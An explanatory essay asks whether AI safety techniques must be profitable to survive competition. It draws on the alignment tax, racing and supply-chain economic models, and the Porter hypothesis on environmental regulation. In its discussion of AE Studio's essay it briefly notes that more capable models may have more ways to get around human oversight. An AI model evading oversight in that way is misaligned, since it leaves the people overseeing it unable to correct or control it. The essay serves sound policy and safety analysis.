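# Must AI safety techniques be profitable to survive competition?

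## The claim and the comparison with environmental rules

AI safety techniques are methods for making an AI model less likely to do harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release and monitor them in use. These methods can cost money, delay a release or make a model less useful to some customers, and competitors can leave them out if no rule requires them. If a developer uses a technique that its competitors do not have to use, will the developer still be using it a few years later?

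Some researchers and companies think a safety technique will last only if it also makes the developer's models more profitable. They therefore look for safety methods that customers would pay for anyway, and some hope to find them in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School proposed a similar idea in 1991, that strict environmental rules can make firms more competitive. Economists have spent the three decades since then studying whether a costly constraint can pay for itself.

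### Interpretability, probes and RLHF

A language model is a large collection of numbers, which an automatic training process adjusts until the model predicts text well. The finished model converts a sentence into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces the next word from the result. No programmer wrote those intermediate steps, and the raw numbers mean little to a person. Interpretability is the set of methods for finding out what a model represents and computes in those steps. It matters for safety because a model's answers can look fine even when something is wrong with the process behind them. It may also help developers build models. *Intentional design*, by Goodfire, a company that specialises in the field, describes plans to use interpretability to steer training while it is under way.

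A probe, one of the simplest interpretability tools, is a small classifier that detects a single property from a model's internal activity. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* uses the example of a probe for cats. Researchers prompt a model with cats in many contexts and record its internal numbers each time. The pattern these recordings share then serves as a detector for the concept. A probe for lying, built the same way, would be a primitive lie detector that checks the model's activity rather than its words.

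Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes a model instead of examining it. The developer collects typical requests, and people write good answers to some of them for the model to imitate. People then compare the model's answers and mark the better ones. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict what people will prefer, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. (In a variant called RLAIF, an AI model does the comparing.) What the model learns depends on the raters, so if they prefer answers that are both helpful and harmless, training pushes the model towards both at once.

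### The alignment tax

Researchers call what a developer gives up by making a model safe the alignment tax, or safety tax. Paul Christiano, who led the invention of RLHF at OpenAI according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, introduced the term in a talk in August 2019 and credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its owner wants and an AI that is competent, and defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" (quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*). *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) defines it as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one. The comparison is with the model that the same developer could have released without the safety work, not with an older or weaker one.

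Money is only part of the cost. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separated three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability at some task. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra computing power that the safer model needs to catch up. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, the tax is 100%.
- A development tax is the expense of the safety work: researchers, computing power and payment for human raters. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback, was 5–20% of what GPT-3 itself had cost to develop.
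- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. For GPT-3 the alignment steps took about nine months. Later models needed about three, because OpenAI could reuse much of the code and data.

Which of these is the biggest disadvantage depends on the kind of competition. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) draws a matching distinction between competing on performance, cost and date. In a race that the first finisher wins, a project can lose because of a hundred-day delay, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. If AI instead transforms the economy gradually over decades, the same delay hardly matters, and performance and running costs decide the outcome.

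*Alignment Tax*, an entry by markovial on the Alignment Forum, summarises two ways Christiano saw of dealing with the tax. Companies and governments can accept it and hold a system back until it is aligned. Alternatively, researchers can reduce the tax, by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align, until developers are willing to accept what remains. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, the safety organisation Redwood Research restates these as a larger "safety budget" and better "safety tech". It warns that a developer acting under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will spend the budget on whatever satisfies them, which may not be what reduces risk most for the money.

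How far can the tax shrink? In markovial's best case it reaches zero, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, argued in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) that it could go lower still, with a model becoming more capable because of its safety properties. The model in Jensen and colleagues' paper shows what this means in symbols. They write the safety of a system as

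s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

where s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, X is the computing power spent on safety, p is the system's performance, and A and α describe how productive safety work is. The size of the tax sits in θ. When θ is 1, a 1% rise in performance lowers s by about 1% unless the developer spends more on safety. When θ is zero the trade-off is gone, and when it is negative, better performance brings safety along with it. Jensen and colleagues think θ could be low where the market counts only safe products as good ones, and give self-driving cars as an example.

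Readers of AE Studio's essay disputed whether a negative alignment tax makes sense. One pointed out that a developer could run RLHF with raters told to reward only helpfulness. Against that baseline, the harmlessness part of RLHF still carries a tax, even if RLHF as a whole improves the product. Another reader argued that alignment work may well make AI more useful on average, while building a safe transformative AI may still be much harder than building the nearest dangerous one. AE Studio partly conceded both points but replied that some alignment techniques might still be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. The choice of baseline matters for competition because a rival can copy only the part of a technique that sells.

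### The survival claim

The survival claim is that a safety technique lasts under competition only if it also raises the developer's profit. One clear case of a technique that lasts despite costing the developer money on balance would refute this as a universal law, and a fair number of such cases would refute it even as a rule of thumb. A profitable technique that disappeared would not be a counterexample, since the claim is only that profit is necessary.

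The claim that safety techniques must be profitable to survive is easy to confuse with two weaker claims. One is that profit helps a technique last, though the law or the convictions of a company's staff could also sustain it. The other is that profitable techniques spread faster, which concerns how quickly developers adopt a technique, not whether they keep it. Both could be true even if the survival claim is false. If profit merely helps, a funder can sensibly pay for research on a technique even if it never sells, but if the survival claim is true, that research produces at best a temporary gain unless somebody finds a commercial use for the technique.

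A technique is "profitable" here if a developer earns more with it than without it, ignoring any government penalty for dropping it. If avoided fines counted, a large enough fine would make any technique profitable, and the claim could hardly be false.

Here, a technique survives if leading developers still use it at full strength after a rival was able to build and sell a competing model without it. A filter that a company has loosened until it stops almost nothing has not survived. Continued use by academics or small firms is not enough, because the most capable models carry the largest risks.

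The main reason to doubt that safety will be profitable by itself is externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. A factory that empties waste into a river harms people downstream, but the harm doesn't reduce its profits unless somebody makes it pay. Similarly, a model that helps a swindler write convincing letters harms the recipients, who are neither the developer nor its customer. Jensen and colleagues make the same point about the largest risks, arguing that developers who do not bear the full risk of misalignment may move spending from safety to performance to be first. Some safety benefits do go to customers, who gain directly when a model they rely on makes fewer false statements, and may pay for that.

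### The Porter hypothesis and its three versions

Pollution is the standard example of an externality, and until 1991 nearly all economists held that forcing a firm to reduce it must lower the firm's profits. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2010) gives the reasoning: if a profitable way to pollute less existed, a profit-maximising firm would already be using it. Porter replied that strict environmental rules "do not inevitably hinder competitive advantage against foreign rivals" and often improve it. In 1995 he and Claas van der Linde argued that pollution is often a waste of resources, and that strict but well-designed rules can lead to innovations that recover some of the cost of complying, and sometimes more than all of it. They called these gains innovation offsets. For instance, a firm might find a way to use less of a costly chemical or spend less on waste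 disposal.

The hypothesis in this form was hard to test because people meant different things by it. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, distinguished three versions, whose names later economists have largely kept.

The weak version holds that a constraint leads firms to innovate to meet it. When American clean-air rules limited the vapours from industrial coatings, manufacturers developed paints that gave off less. Jaffe and Palmer assumed that the firm still loses overall, because adding a constraint cannot improve the best available solution. Ambec and colleagues use the term more loosely, for innovation that may help or hurt the firm, and this looser sense is more useful here. For AI, the weak version implies that pressure to be safe leads to cheaper safety techniques. A developer that must check every answer for dangerous content might begin with a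 second large model that reads each one, and later replace it with a probe that costs almost nothing to run. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that such pressure can come from competition as well as law, because competition to release new models has given developers strong incentives to build better alignment tools.

The strong version is the further claim that the innovation often more than covers the cost of the constraint, so the firm ends up more productive or more profitable. This requires that firms don't already find every profitable opportunity. For AI, it means that safety techniques leave the developer richer than it would have been without any constraint, which is harder to achieve than doing better than rivals. Jaffe and Palmer note that a firm with a head start in pollution control would prosper under new rules even if only the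 weak version were true. Likewise, a developer that had already invested heavily in safety could gain from a safety rule that made the industry as a whole poorer.

Economists now usually state the narrow version as the claim that flexible rules cause more innovation than prescriptive ones. Porter wanted regulators to set outcomes and let firms choose how to reach them. Nearly all the American environmental rules that Jaffe and Palmer knew prescribed both the goal and the means. In AI, a flexible rule might require that a model give dangerous instructions in no more than a stated share of test attempts, and let the developer choose how to meet that limit. A prescriptive rule might require every developer to use RLHF or a particular filter. The narrow version predicts that requiring results works better than requiring methods, which assumes that somebody can measure the results.

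All three versions differ from the survival claim, because Porter wrote about rules that a government enforces, while the survival claim concerns techniques that a rival is free to omit. If the survival claim is true, only techniques that more than pay for themselves would last, so the future of AI safety under competition depends heavily on whether something like the strong version holds for AI. If the survival claim is false, the strong version would still be good news but would matter less.

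### Alignment as clean energy

*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, a 2025 essay by AE Studio, makes the optimistic case by comparing alignment with renewable power. Many policymakers in Washington had by then grown wary of safety as a drag on innovation. For decades people dismissed clean energy as an expensive luxury, but solar power has fallen from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 today, and in many regions solar and wind are now cheaper than fossil fuels. The essay cites Georgetown, Texas, a conservative city that moved to fully renewable electricity in 2015 because wind and solar promised lower and more stable costs. AE Studio expects aligned AI to follow a similar course and become the competitive choice once reliable, trustworthy behaviour has commercial value.

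The argument contains two mechanisms. A safety technique may improve the product immediately, or it may cost extra at first and become cheaper with investment. RLHF is the core analogy for the first. Nearly all leading developers use it, and AE Studio argues that they do so because competition requires it, not necessarily because they care about alignment. The solar figures illustrate only the second mechanism, and AE Studio attributes the fall in price to deliberate research, policy support and growing scale, not to the market alone. It therefore asks for public support through grants, computing credits and preferential government contracts for firms that adopt the best alignment methods, without penalties for those that do not. It also suggests that data centres on federal land set aside a share of their computing power for alignment research that does not hold capabilities back.

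AE Studio rejects the general assumption that safety is a drain, but does not claim that every alignment technique will have a negative tax. It concedes that methods like the ones it lists are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems and that a more capable model may have more ways to get around human oversight.

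## When competition removes a safety technique

A developer that drops a safety technique saves its cost and loses whatever the technique was earning or preventing. Let c be the yearly cost of the technique, including sales lost because the model is slower, later or less capable. Let v be the extra revenue or savings it brings in. The technique may also avoid expected private losses d, such as damages owed to victims and customers lost after an accident, and expected government penalties f for operating without it. An expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Keeping the technique pays when

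v + d + f ≥ c

A developer may also have spare profit, s, beyond what it needs to keep its investors and its place in the market. It can then keep a technique that loses money, provided the loss is no more than s. (In the formula by Jensen and colleagues s stood for safety. From here on it means spare profit.)

Read literally, the survival claim is that a technique lasts only if the safer model earns enough extra to cover the technique's cost (v is at least c). That holds only if d, f and s are all negligible. The earlier definition of "profitable" is slightly broader because it also counts lawsuits and lost customers, leaving out only government penalties. On that definition, a technique is profitable when v + d exceeds c, and the claim fails wherever f or s is large enough to cover the remaining gap.

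Price competition between developers reduces s. A rival that releases sooner without the technique raises c, because each week of delay then loses the developer more sales. But competition can also raise v and d, because customers who dislike an unreliable model can switch to another. Spare profit only allows a company to keep an unprofitable technique, and someone there still has to want to keep it.

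Competition can remove a safety technique even when its total benefits exceed its cost. In an invented example, a monitoring system costs a developer $30m a year and brings in $10m from customers who value it. It also lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the developer $500m, so the system avoids an expected private loss of $5m a year. No law requires the system, so f is zero. The developer is $15m a year worse off with the system, and drops it if it has no spare profit. The same accident would do $10bn of uncompensated harm to other people, so the system was also preventing an expected $100m of public harm a year.

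| $ million a year | As it stands | Cheaper technique | Penalty for dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (c) | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Revenue and savings (v) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Private losses avoided (d) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Penalties avoided (f) | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Net gain from keeping it | −15 | 0 | 0 |

Engineers could close the gap by halving the cost to $15m. A regulator could close it with an expected penalty of $15m, such as a $30m fine with a 50% chance of catching the developer. Courts could close it by holding the developer liable for $2bn of the damage instead of $500m, which would raise d to $20m. A developer with $15m of spare profit could also cover the gap itself.

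### Developers in a race

The condition above treats rivals as a fixed background. In a race, what a developer gains by cutting safety depends on what the others do, and Jensen and colleagues model that dependence. Each developer buys computing power at a price r and divides it between safety and performance. Performance grows as a power of the computing power spent on it, with exponent β. Safety follows the formula given earlier, where α is the exponent on safety spending and θ sets the size of the alignment tax. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, so two equally good developers each win half the time. The winner receives a prize worth 1, unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody receives it and every developer pays a cost D. In the main version of the model any developer can cause the disaster, and each developer tries to maximise

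σ · q − (1 − σ) · D − r · X

where σ is the probability that there is no disaster, q is the developer's chance of winning and X is all the computing power it buys.

If one of two identical developers raises its performance by 1%, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 50.25%. Once the other does the same, the odds are even again, but if both took the computing power from safety, both systems are now more dangerous. Neither can be the first to stop diverting computing power from safety without falling behind. Each developer counts the extra risk to its own prize and its own D, but not the risk it adds for its rival.

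Safety spending never falls to zero in this model, even though no customer pays for it, because a developer that spends nothing on safety is certain to cause a disaster and can't collect the prize. The private loss d keeps some safety in place. The model therefore goes against the literal claim that safety techniques must be profitable to survive, but it supports the underlying worry that competition leaves less safety than the developers would choose together.

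The equations have no neat solution, so Jensen and colleagues had a computer adjust each developer's choice in response to the other's until neither wanted to change. They checked each result at many settings instead of proving it. They found that when the developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance. This multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds fall by about 16%. If θ is 0.5, they rise by about 19%. So where the alignment tax is high, cheaper computing power makes the race more dangerous, even if the developers care about safety as much as they did before.

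In another result, giving a single developer spare profit through a large enough subsidy makes the chance of a disaster arbitrarily small, because the others can hardly compete and the subsidised developer can shift its focus from performance to safety. A small subsidy can raise the chance of a disaster. The result also depends on the prize having a fixed size, because a developer that wanted more capable AI for its own sake, or wanted it sooner, would have a reason to hurry even without rivals.

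In this model, giving the advantage to the more cautious developer often doesn't help. If two developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be, subsidising the more worried one can push the other to cut corners on safety to keep up, and the worried one may be unable to make up for it. If they disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, subsidising the one that thinks it is harder helps reliably only when the disagreement is large and only the winner can cause a disaster.

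Fear of a disaster restrains these developers because each one's safety work lowers the total risk. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which it does not restrain them at all. Two players can each deploy a very powerful AI. The first to deploy pays an investment I and, with probability π, the system is safe and earns V. Otherwise both players lose D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

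- for the player who deploys: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the player who waits: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and deploying is better whenever πV is greater than I. If π is 80% and I is $10bn, a player deploys once the prize exceeds $12.5bn, whether the disaster would cost it $100bn or $1,000bn. Counting its own expected loss from a $100bn disaster, it would not break even until the prize reached $37.5bn. A liability that falls only on the player who deploys does not cancel, so having to pay a further $100bn after a failure would raise the prize at which that player deploys from $12.5bn to $37.5bn.

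The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race has begun, and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the benefit of going first. In the survival condition, a shared disaster therefore adds to d only to the extent that the developer's own choice changes its probability. A company convinced that its rivals will cause the disaster anyway has little selfish reason to pay to prevent it.

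Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two causes of risk, the pull of the prize and the laboratories' failure to count the risk to other people. In the model, three laboratories each choose how much computing power to devote to making their models more capable, while their safety effort stays fixed. In the main scenario, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. The prize accounts for about 65% of that difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes. The scenario is illustrative, not an estimate of the real danger, and the prize's share drops to 44% when the assumed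 chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

Gan finds that when one laboratory alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. Gan also finds that if laboratories keep racing, requiring each of them to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, instead of the 5% assumed in the main scenario, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. A safety technique can survive competition without being weakened and still protect people less than it would in a slower industry.

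Some experimental evidence supports the racing assumption. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind led them to make unsafe choices, and their general attitude to risk could not by itself explain those choices. A simple game is weak evidence about companies, which have lawyers, customers and reputations, but the participants did respond to the race roughly as the models assume.

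### A weak rule that lowers safety

Many AI products are made by two companies. One trains a general model, and the other adapts it to a specific use, such as answering medical questions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for such a product. After the regulator announces the minimum, the two companies agree how to split the revenue. The general developer then chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can make it safer. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds.

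Suppose each unit of safety earns 1 in revenue, the two companies share revenue equally, and adding x units of safety costs a company x². With no rule, each company adds 0.25 units, so the product has a safety level of 0.50 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.40, below the 0.50 it already reaches. Safety falls to 0.40, because the rule makes it more profitable for the general developer to do nothing. The specialist must then reach 0.40 by itself, which costs it 0.16 and earns it 0.20, so it complies and keeps a profit of 0.04. The general developer collects 0.20 without spending anything, more than the 0.1875 it made before. Without the rule, doing nothing would have earned the general developer only 0.125, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25. In this example, any minimum above 0.375 and below 0.50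 lowers safety, and a weaker one changes nothing.

Laufer and colleagues prove that every such game has at least one minimum of this kind, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue. They also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the companies choose performance as well as safety. They found the effect there too, mostly when the minimum was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist.

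Rules on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the general developer must reach 0.50 and the finished product must reach 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without the rules, each company wants the other to invest more but can't trust a promise to do so. The rules make that promise binding. Companies therefore have a reason to ask for regulation that raises their own costs.

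In the survival condition, a penalty f on one company changes v for another. The general developer used to earn money from its safety work because that work made the final product safer. Once the specialist has to reach 0.40 anyway, about the first 0.15 of the general developer's work only saves the specialist money, and the fixed revenue split gives the general developer none of that saving. This happens even though customers in this market pay for safety.

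### Safety investment that reduces a firm's own costs

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines a similar supply chain with one model provider and several competing firms that use its model. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to talk to customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency has a reason of its own to want a safer model. The companies move in this order:

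1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Investment here means collecting or generating data for safety training. Writing N for the effective amount of that data, a firm's cost for each unit it produces is

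a + b/N^β

Here a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for having too little safety data, and β now describes how quickly more data reduces that penalty. If β is 0.5, a firm needs four times the data to halve the penalty. The provider's data helps every firm but fits each firm's task less well than the firm's own data, so n data points from the provider count as only n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. A firm that adds k points of its own has an effective total of N = k + n^ρ.

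A firm adds data until one more point saves it exactly what the point costs. The amount it adds is

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the price of a data point, and A measures how much profit the firm gains when its unit cost falls. In effect the firm has a target, k_m, and fills the gap the provider leaves. If the target is 1,000 and the provider's data is worth 300, the firm adds 700. If the provider's data is worth 600, the firm adds 400, and the total is the same. The product becomes safer only when the provider's data is worth more than 1,000.

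Competition between the firms pushes this target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. This is the reverse of the race between AI developers, where a developer wins by cutting safety. But in Tsoy's model competition also shrinks each firm's profits, and a firm with less profit at stake gains less by avoiding accidents, so the target falls as more firms enter the market.

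The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because it bears the whole cost of its safety work but receives only part of the benefit. It pays for this work before it negotiates any fees, and the negotiation then divides the value that the model creates for each firm. With subscription fees, the provider receives a share φ of that value, where φ is its bargaining power and lies between zero and one. With fees per token (a token is a small piece of text), its share is smaller. If φ and ρ are both one half and the firms are still adding data of their own, a provider charging subscription fees invests about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The firms would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but each bargains alone.

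How much this matters for safety depends on the firms' target. Firms make up any missing safety up to the target themselves, so the industry pays too much for the same safety. Nobody makes up what is missing beyond the target, and the product is less safe than it could profitably have been. Tsoy says only that the provider may invest too little, because the firms' competition over safety also encourages investment and can make the provider's work more valuable to them than to the industry as a whole.

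In this model, if firms find it costly to switch between providers, adding more providers lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. If switching were free, providers would bid their fees down until they made no spare profit from their clients, as in the case at the start of this section.

Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' use of simplified quadratic costs and their omission of competition between firms and the details of bargaining. The two sets of formulas show how the difference arises. In the example with a minimum of 0.40, the specialist wanted to add 0.25 to whatever it received, so when the general developer did nothing, the rule forced the specialist to do more than it had planned. The firms in Tsoy's model aim for a fixed total, so a minimum at or below k_m requires nothing new of them, however little the provider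 does. Such a minimum can't shift any work onto them and has no effect.

In Tsoy's model, a stricter minimum raises safety, and the provider has no reason to cut back because its fee depends on what the firm has left after paying for the firm's own safety work. If the provider left more of the work to the firm, the firm would have less to share and the fee would fall. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the general developer avoids that loss because the companies agree on a revenue split in advance. A regulator would therefore need to know how companies divide the work and the money to tell whether a weak rule on the finished product is harmless. Very strict rules can drive companies out of the market in both models, and Tsoy also assumes that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly.

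Tsoy's results apply only to errors such as toxic answers or unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more training data. The model excludes catastrophic harm and assumes that extra safety investment never makes an AI system less useful, which rules out a filter that blocks dangerous requests but also annoys legitimate customers. The term a already reflects the most profitable balance between safety and usefulness, and more data only brings the system closer to that balance. The performance tax, which drives much of the race in Jensen and colleagues' model, therefore does not affect the investment decision in Tsoy's.

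### Who bears the harm

The models reach different conclusions about whether competition helps or hurts safety largely because they differ in who bears the harm. Tsoy's travel agency loses money when its chatbot misleads a customer, and it loses more when the customer can go to another agency, so competition gives it a reason to pay for safety. By contrast, the losses of a swindler's victims enter b only if a court or regulator makes the firm pay. In the racing models, a disaster also harms the developer, but the developer counts only its own share of the damage and gets the full advantage of being faster.

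Markets should therefore supply a fair amount of the safety that customers notice, such as accurate answers and agents that don't delete their files, but too little of the safety that mainly protects outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar view without a formal model. It finds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious ones. Its example of harm to outsiders is an AI system that makes sexual images of people without their consent, which harms the victims but not the developer.

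Many techniques serve customers and also protect the public, as RLHF does when it makes a model more helpful and less willing to assist with a weapon. Customers then pay for some public protection without intending to, though a rival can still copy only the part that sells. Techniques that protect only outsiders have v and d close to zero, so they survive only if they cost very little, there is a penalty for leaving them out, or the developer has money to spare.

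## How a constraint could pay for itself

The strong version of the Porter hypothesis holds only if firms overlook profitable improvements. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, argued that firms often do, and that a strict rule can prompt them to look for those improvements.

### From a rule to a saving

Porter and van der Linde thought that firms miss profitable opportunities all the time, despite the economists' saying that nobody finds a $10 bill on the ground because somebody would already have picked it up. Managers have limited attention and often know little about the waste in their own factories. One large producer of organic chemicals thought it had 40 waste streams, until a careful audit found 497. Organisations are also slow to change, and a decision that suits a manager may not suit the company.

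Their evidence for this was Green Lights, a voluntary programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Firms that joined promised to examine all their uses of electricity, and the agency advised them on efficient lighting, heating and cooling. Nearly 80% of the lighting projects the firms reported paid back their cost within two years, yet the firms carried them out only after joining.

The next step in the argument is that pollution is usually a form of waste. A firm that releases a chemical has bought material that it failed to turn into something it could sell, and it often pays again to store, handle and dispose of what is left. Reducing pollution should therefore save money more often than not, if somebody makes the firm look. In Porter and van der Linde's account, a well-designed rule can serve six purposes:

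1. It points firms towards likely waste and possible technical improvements.
2. If it requires them to gather information, it makes them aware of what they discharge. One American law made more than 20,000 factories report their releases of some 320 toxic chemicals.
3. It makes firms more certain that an investment in cleaner methods will be worth something.
4. It puts pressure on them to innovate, as a strong competitor or a demanding customer would.
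5. It stops one firm from gaining on the others by skipping the investment while the new methods are still unproven.
6. It improves the environment even where innovation does not cover the whole cost of complying.

With the sixth purpose, Porter and van der Linde conceded that some rules cost firms money on balance, especially in the early years.

They also thought strict rules could be cheaper than lax ones. A firm can meet a lax rule by adding treatment equipment at the end of the pipe, which costs money and leaves the rest of the factory unchanged. A strict rule may force the firm to redesign the process itself, which raises the cost of complying but may increase savings by more.

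Better treatment equipment only makes compliance cheaper, which lowers c, the cost of the technique in the survival condition. Innovation offsets go further and raise v, the extra revenue or savings. One kind, the product offset, makes the product better or cheaper, or leaves the user with less to throw away. The other, the process offset, makes production more efficient, for example through higher yields, less downtime or lower energy use.

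Raytheon, an American electronics and defence company, obtained both kinds of benefit. In 1990 it had to stop cleaning circuit boards after soldering with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Its scientists first thought they could not eliminate CFCs completely, but they eventually adopted a reusable cleaning agent based on terpenes, a family of plant compounds. Average product quality rose because the old agent had sometimes damaged the products. Operating costs also fell.

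Dow Chemical's case is a process offset. Dow used caustic soda to scrub hydrochloric gas and let the wastewater evaporate in ponds. Federal and state rules required it to close some of the ponds. Dow redesigned the process to scrub with water first and then with caustic soda, which let it use less caustic soda and reuse part of the waste elsewhere in the plant. The change cost $250,000 and saved $2.4m a year, so it paid for itself in less than six weeks. It also cut caustic waste by 6,000 tons a year and hydrochloric acid waste by 80 tons.

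If the government had later repealed these rules, neither company would have had an obvious reason to go back to its old method. A temporary rule can therefore lead a firm to adopt a technique that it later keeps because it is profitable. If the offset covers only part of the cost, continued use of the technique still depends on the rule.

### The objection about unclaimed profits

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that such offsets are special cases. A firm should not need a rule to make a profitable change. It is also unclear why a regulator would spot the opportunity before the people who run the factory.

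Resources for the Future, the Washington research institute where all three worked, had published an earlier form of the objection. Looking for savings costs money, so a sensible firm looks only when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. Suppose a search costs $50,000 and has a 1% chance of finding savings worth $2.4m. The expected gain is $24,000, so the firm does not search. If a rule makes a hundred such firms search, they spend $5m in total and, on average, one of them finds $2.4m. That firm can truthfully say the rule made it richer, although the hundred firms together are $2.6m poorer.

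The result in this example depends on the assumed 1% chance of success. Searching becomes worthwhile once that chance passes about 2.1%, and a rule could raise it that far by directing firms to where the savings are. Porter and van der Linde believed that pollution is a sign of where to look. Resources for the Future doubted that officials know more about profitable technology than firms do, and added that industry would ask for strict rules more often if they raised profits. This last objection is weak against Porter, who claims that firms do not know about the savings until they have to look for them.

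The case studies give some support to both sides. Porter and van der Linde cite a survey by the environmental group INFORM of 181 efforts to prevent waste at 29 American chemical plants, only one of which raised costs overall. But the plants' most common reason for these efforts was the cost of waste disposal, with environmental regulation second, so many of the firms were pursuing savings they could already see.

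National figures support the critics. *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, in The Wilson Quarterly, cites government data used by Palmer and colleagues, which show that the United States spent $102bn on controlling pollution in 1992, against estimated offsets of less than $2bn. Officials at Dow and three other companies from the case studies also told Palmer and colleagues that environmental protection was "a significant net cost", despite some savings. Dow's savings of $2.4m a year covered only a small part of its environmental costs.

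Porter and van der Linde distrusted such figures, because firms report their own costs and nobody measures the benefits of innovation well. They pointed out that industry had expected one set of pulp and paper rules to cost $16.40 per ton, but the actual cost was between $4.00 and $5.50. This is good evidence that firms find cheaper ways to comply, but the rules still cost them money. For the 1992 figures to balance, the true offsets would have to be more than fifty times the estimate.

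Their better defence is that most American rules of the time prescribed particular technologies and so discouraged innovation. The 1992 totals show that the existing rules did not pay for themselves, but not whether well-designed rules would have. However, this defence makes their claim harder to test, because anyone can blame a failed rule on its design.

Very uneven returns to research could explain why some firms profit under rules that cost the economy as a whole money. Ambec and colleagues describe this argument, which comes from the economist David Popp. A few innovations save a great deal of money, but the average one does not cover its cost.

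### Why a firm might miss a profit

Economists have since built models in which a rule really can raise profits. Each model drops an assumption that the objection relies on.

The simplest drops the assumption that firms maximise profit. Ambec and Barla (2006), in *Can Environmental Regulations be Good for Business?*, describe a manager who keeps putting off a good investment. It costs c now and brings in V a year later. (These letters are separate from those in the survival condition.) An ordinary manager multiplies next year's money by a discount factor δ, slightly below one, and invests if

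c < δV

A manager who favours the present applies a further factor β, also below one, whenever the choice is between now and later, and invests only if

c < βδV

Suppose the investment costs $100,000 and returns $120,000 a year later, with δ at 0.95 and β at 0.7. Planning a year ahead, the manager weighs a return worth $114,000 against the $100,000 cost and decides to invest next year. When next year comes, the return feels worth only about $80,000, so the manager waits again. A fine of $31,000, due a year after a missed investment, would be enough to make the manager invest. The firm would never pay the fine and would be better off for facing it. A manager who knows about this tendency to delay can also overcome it without a government, for instance by signing up to an environmental certificate that commits the firm to continuous improvement.

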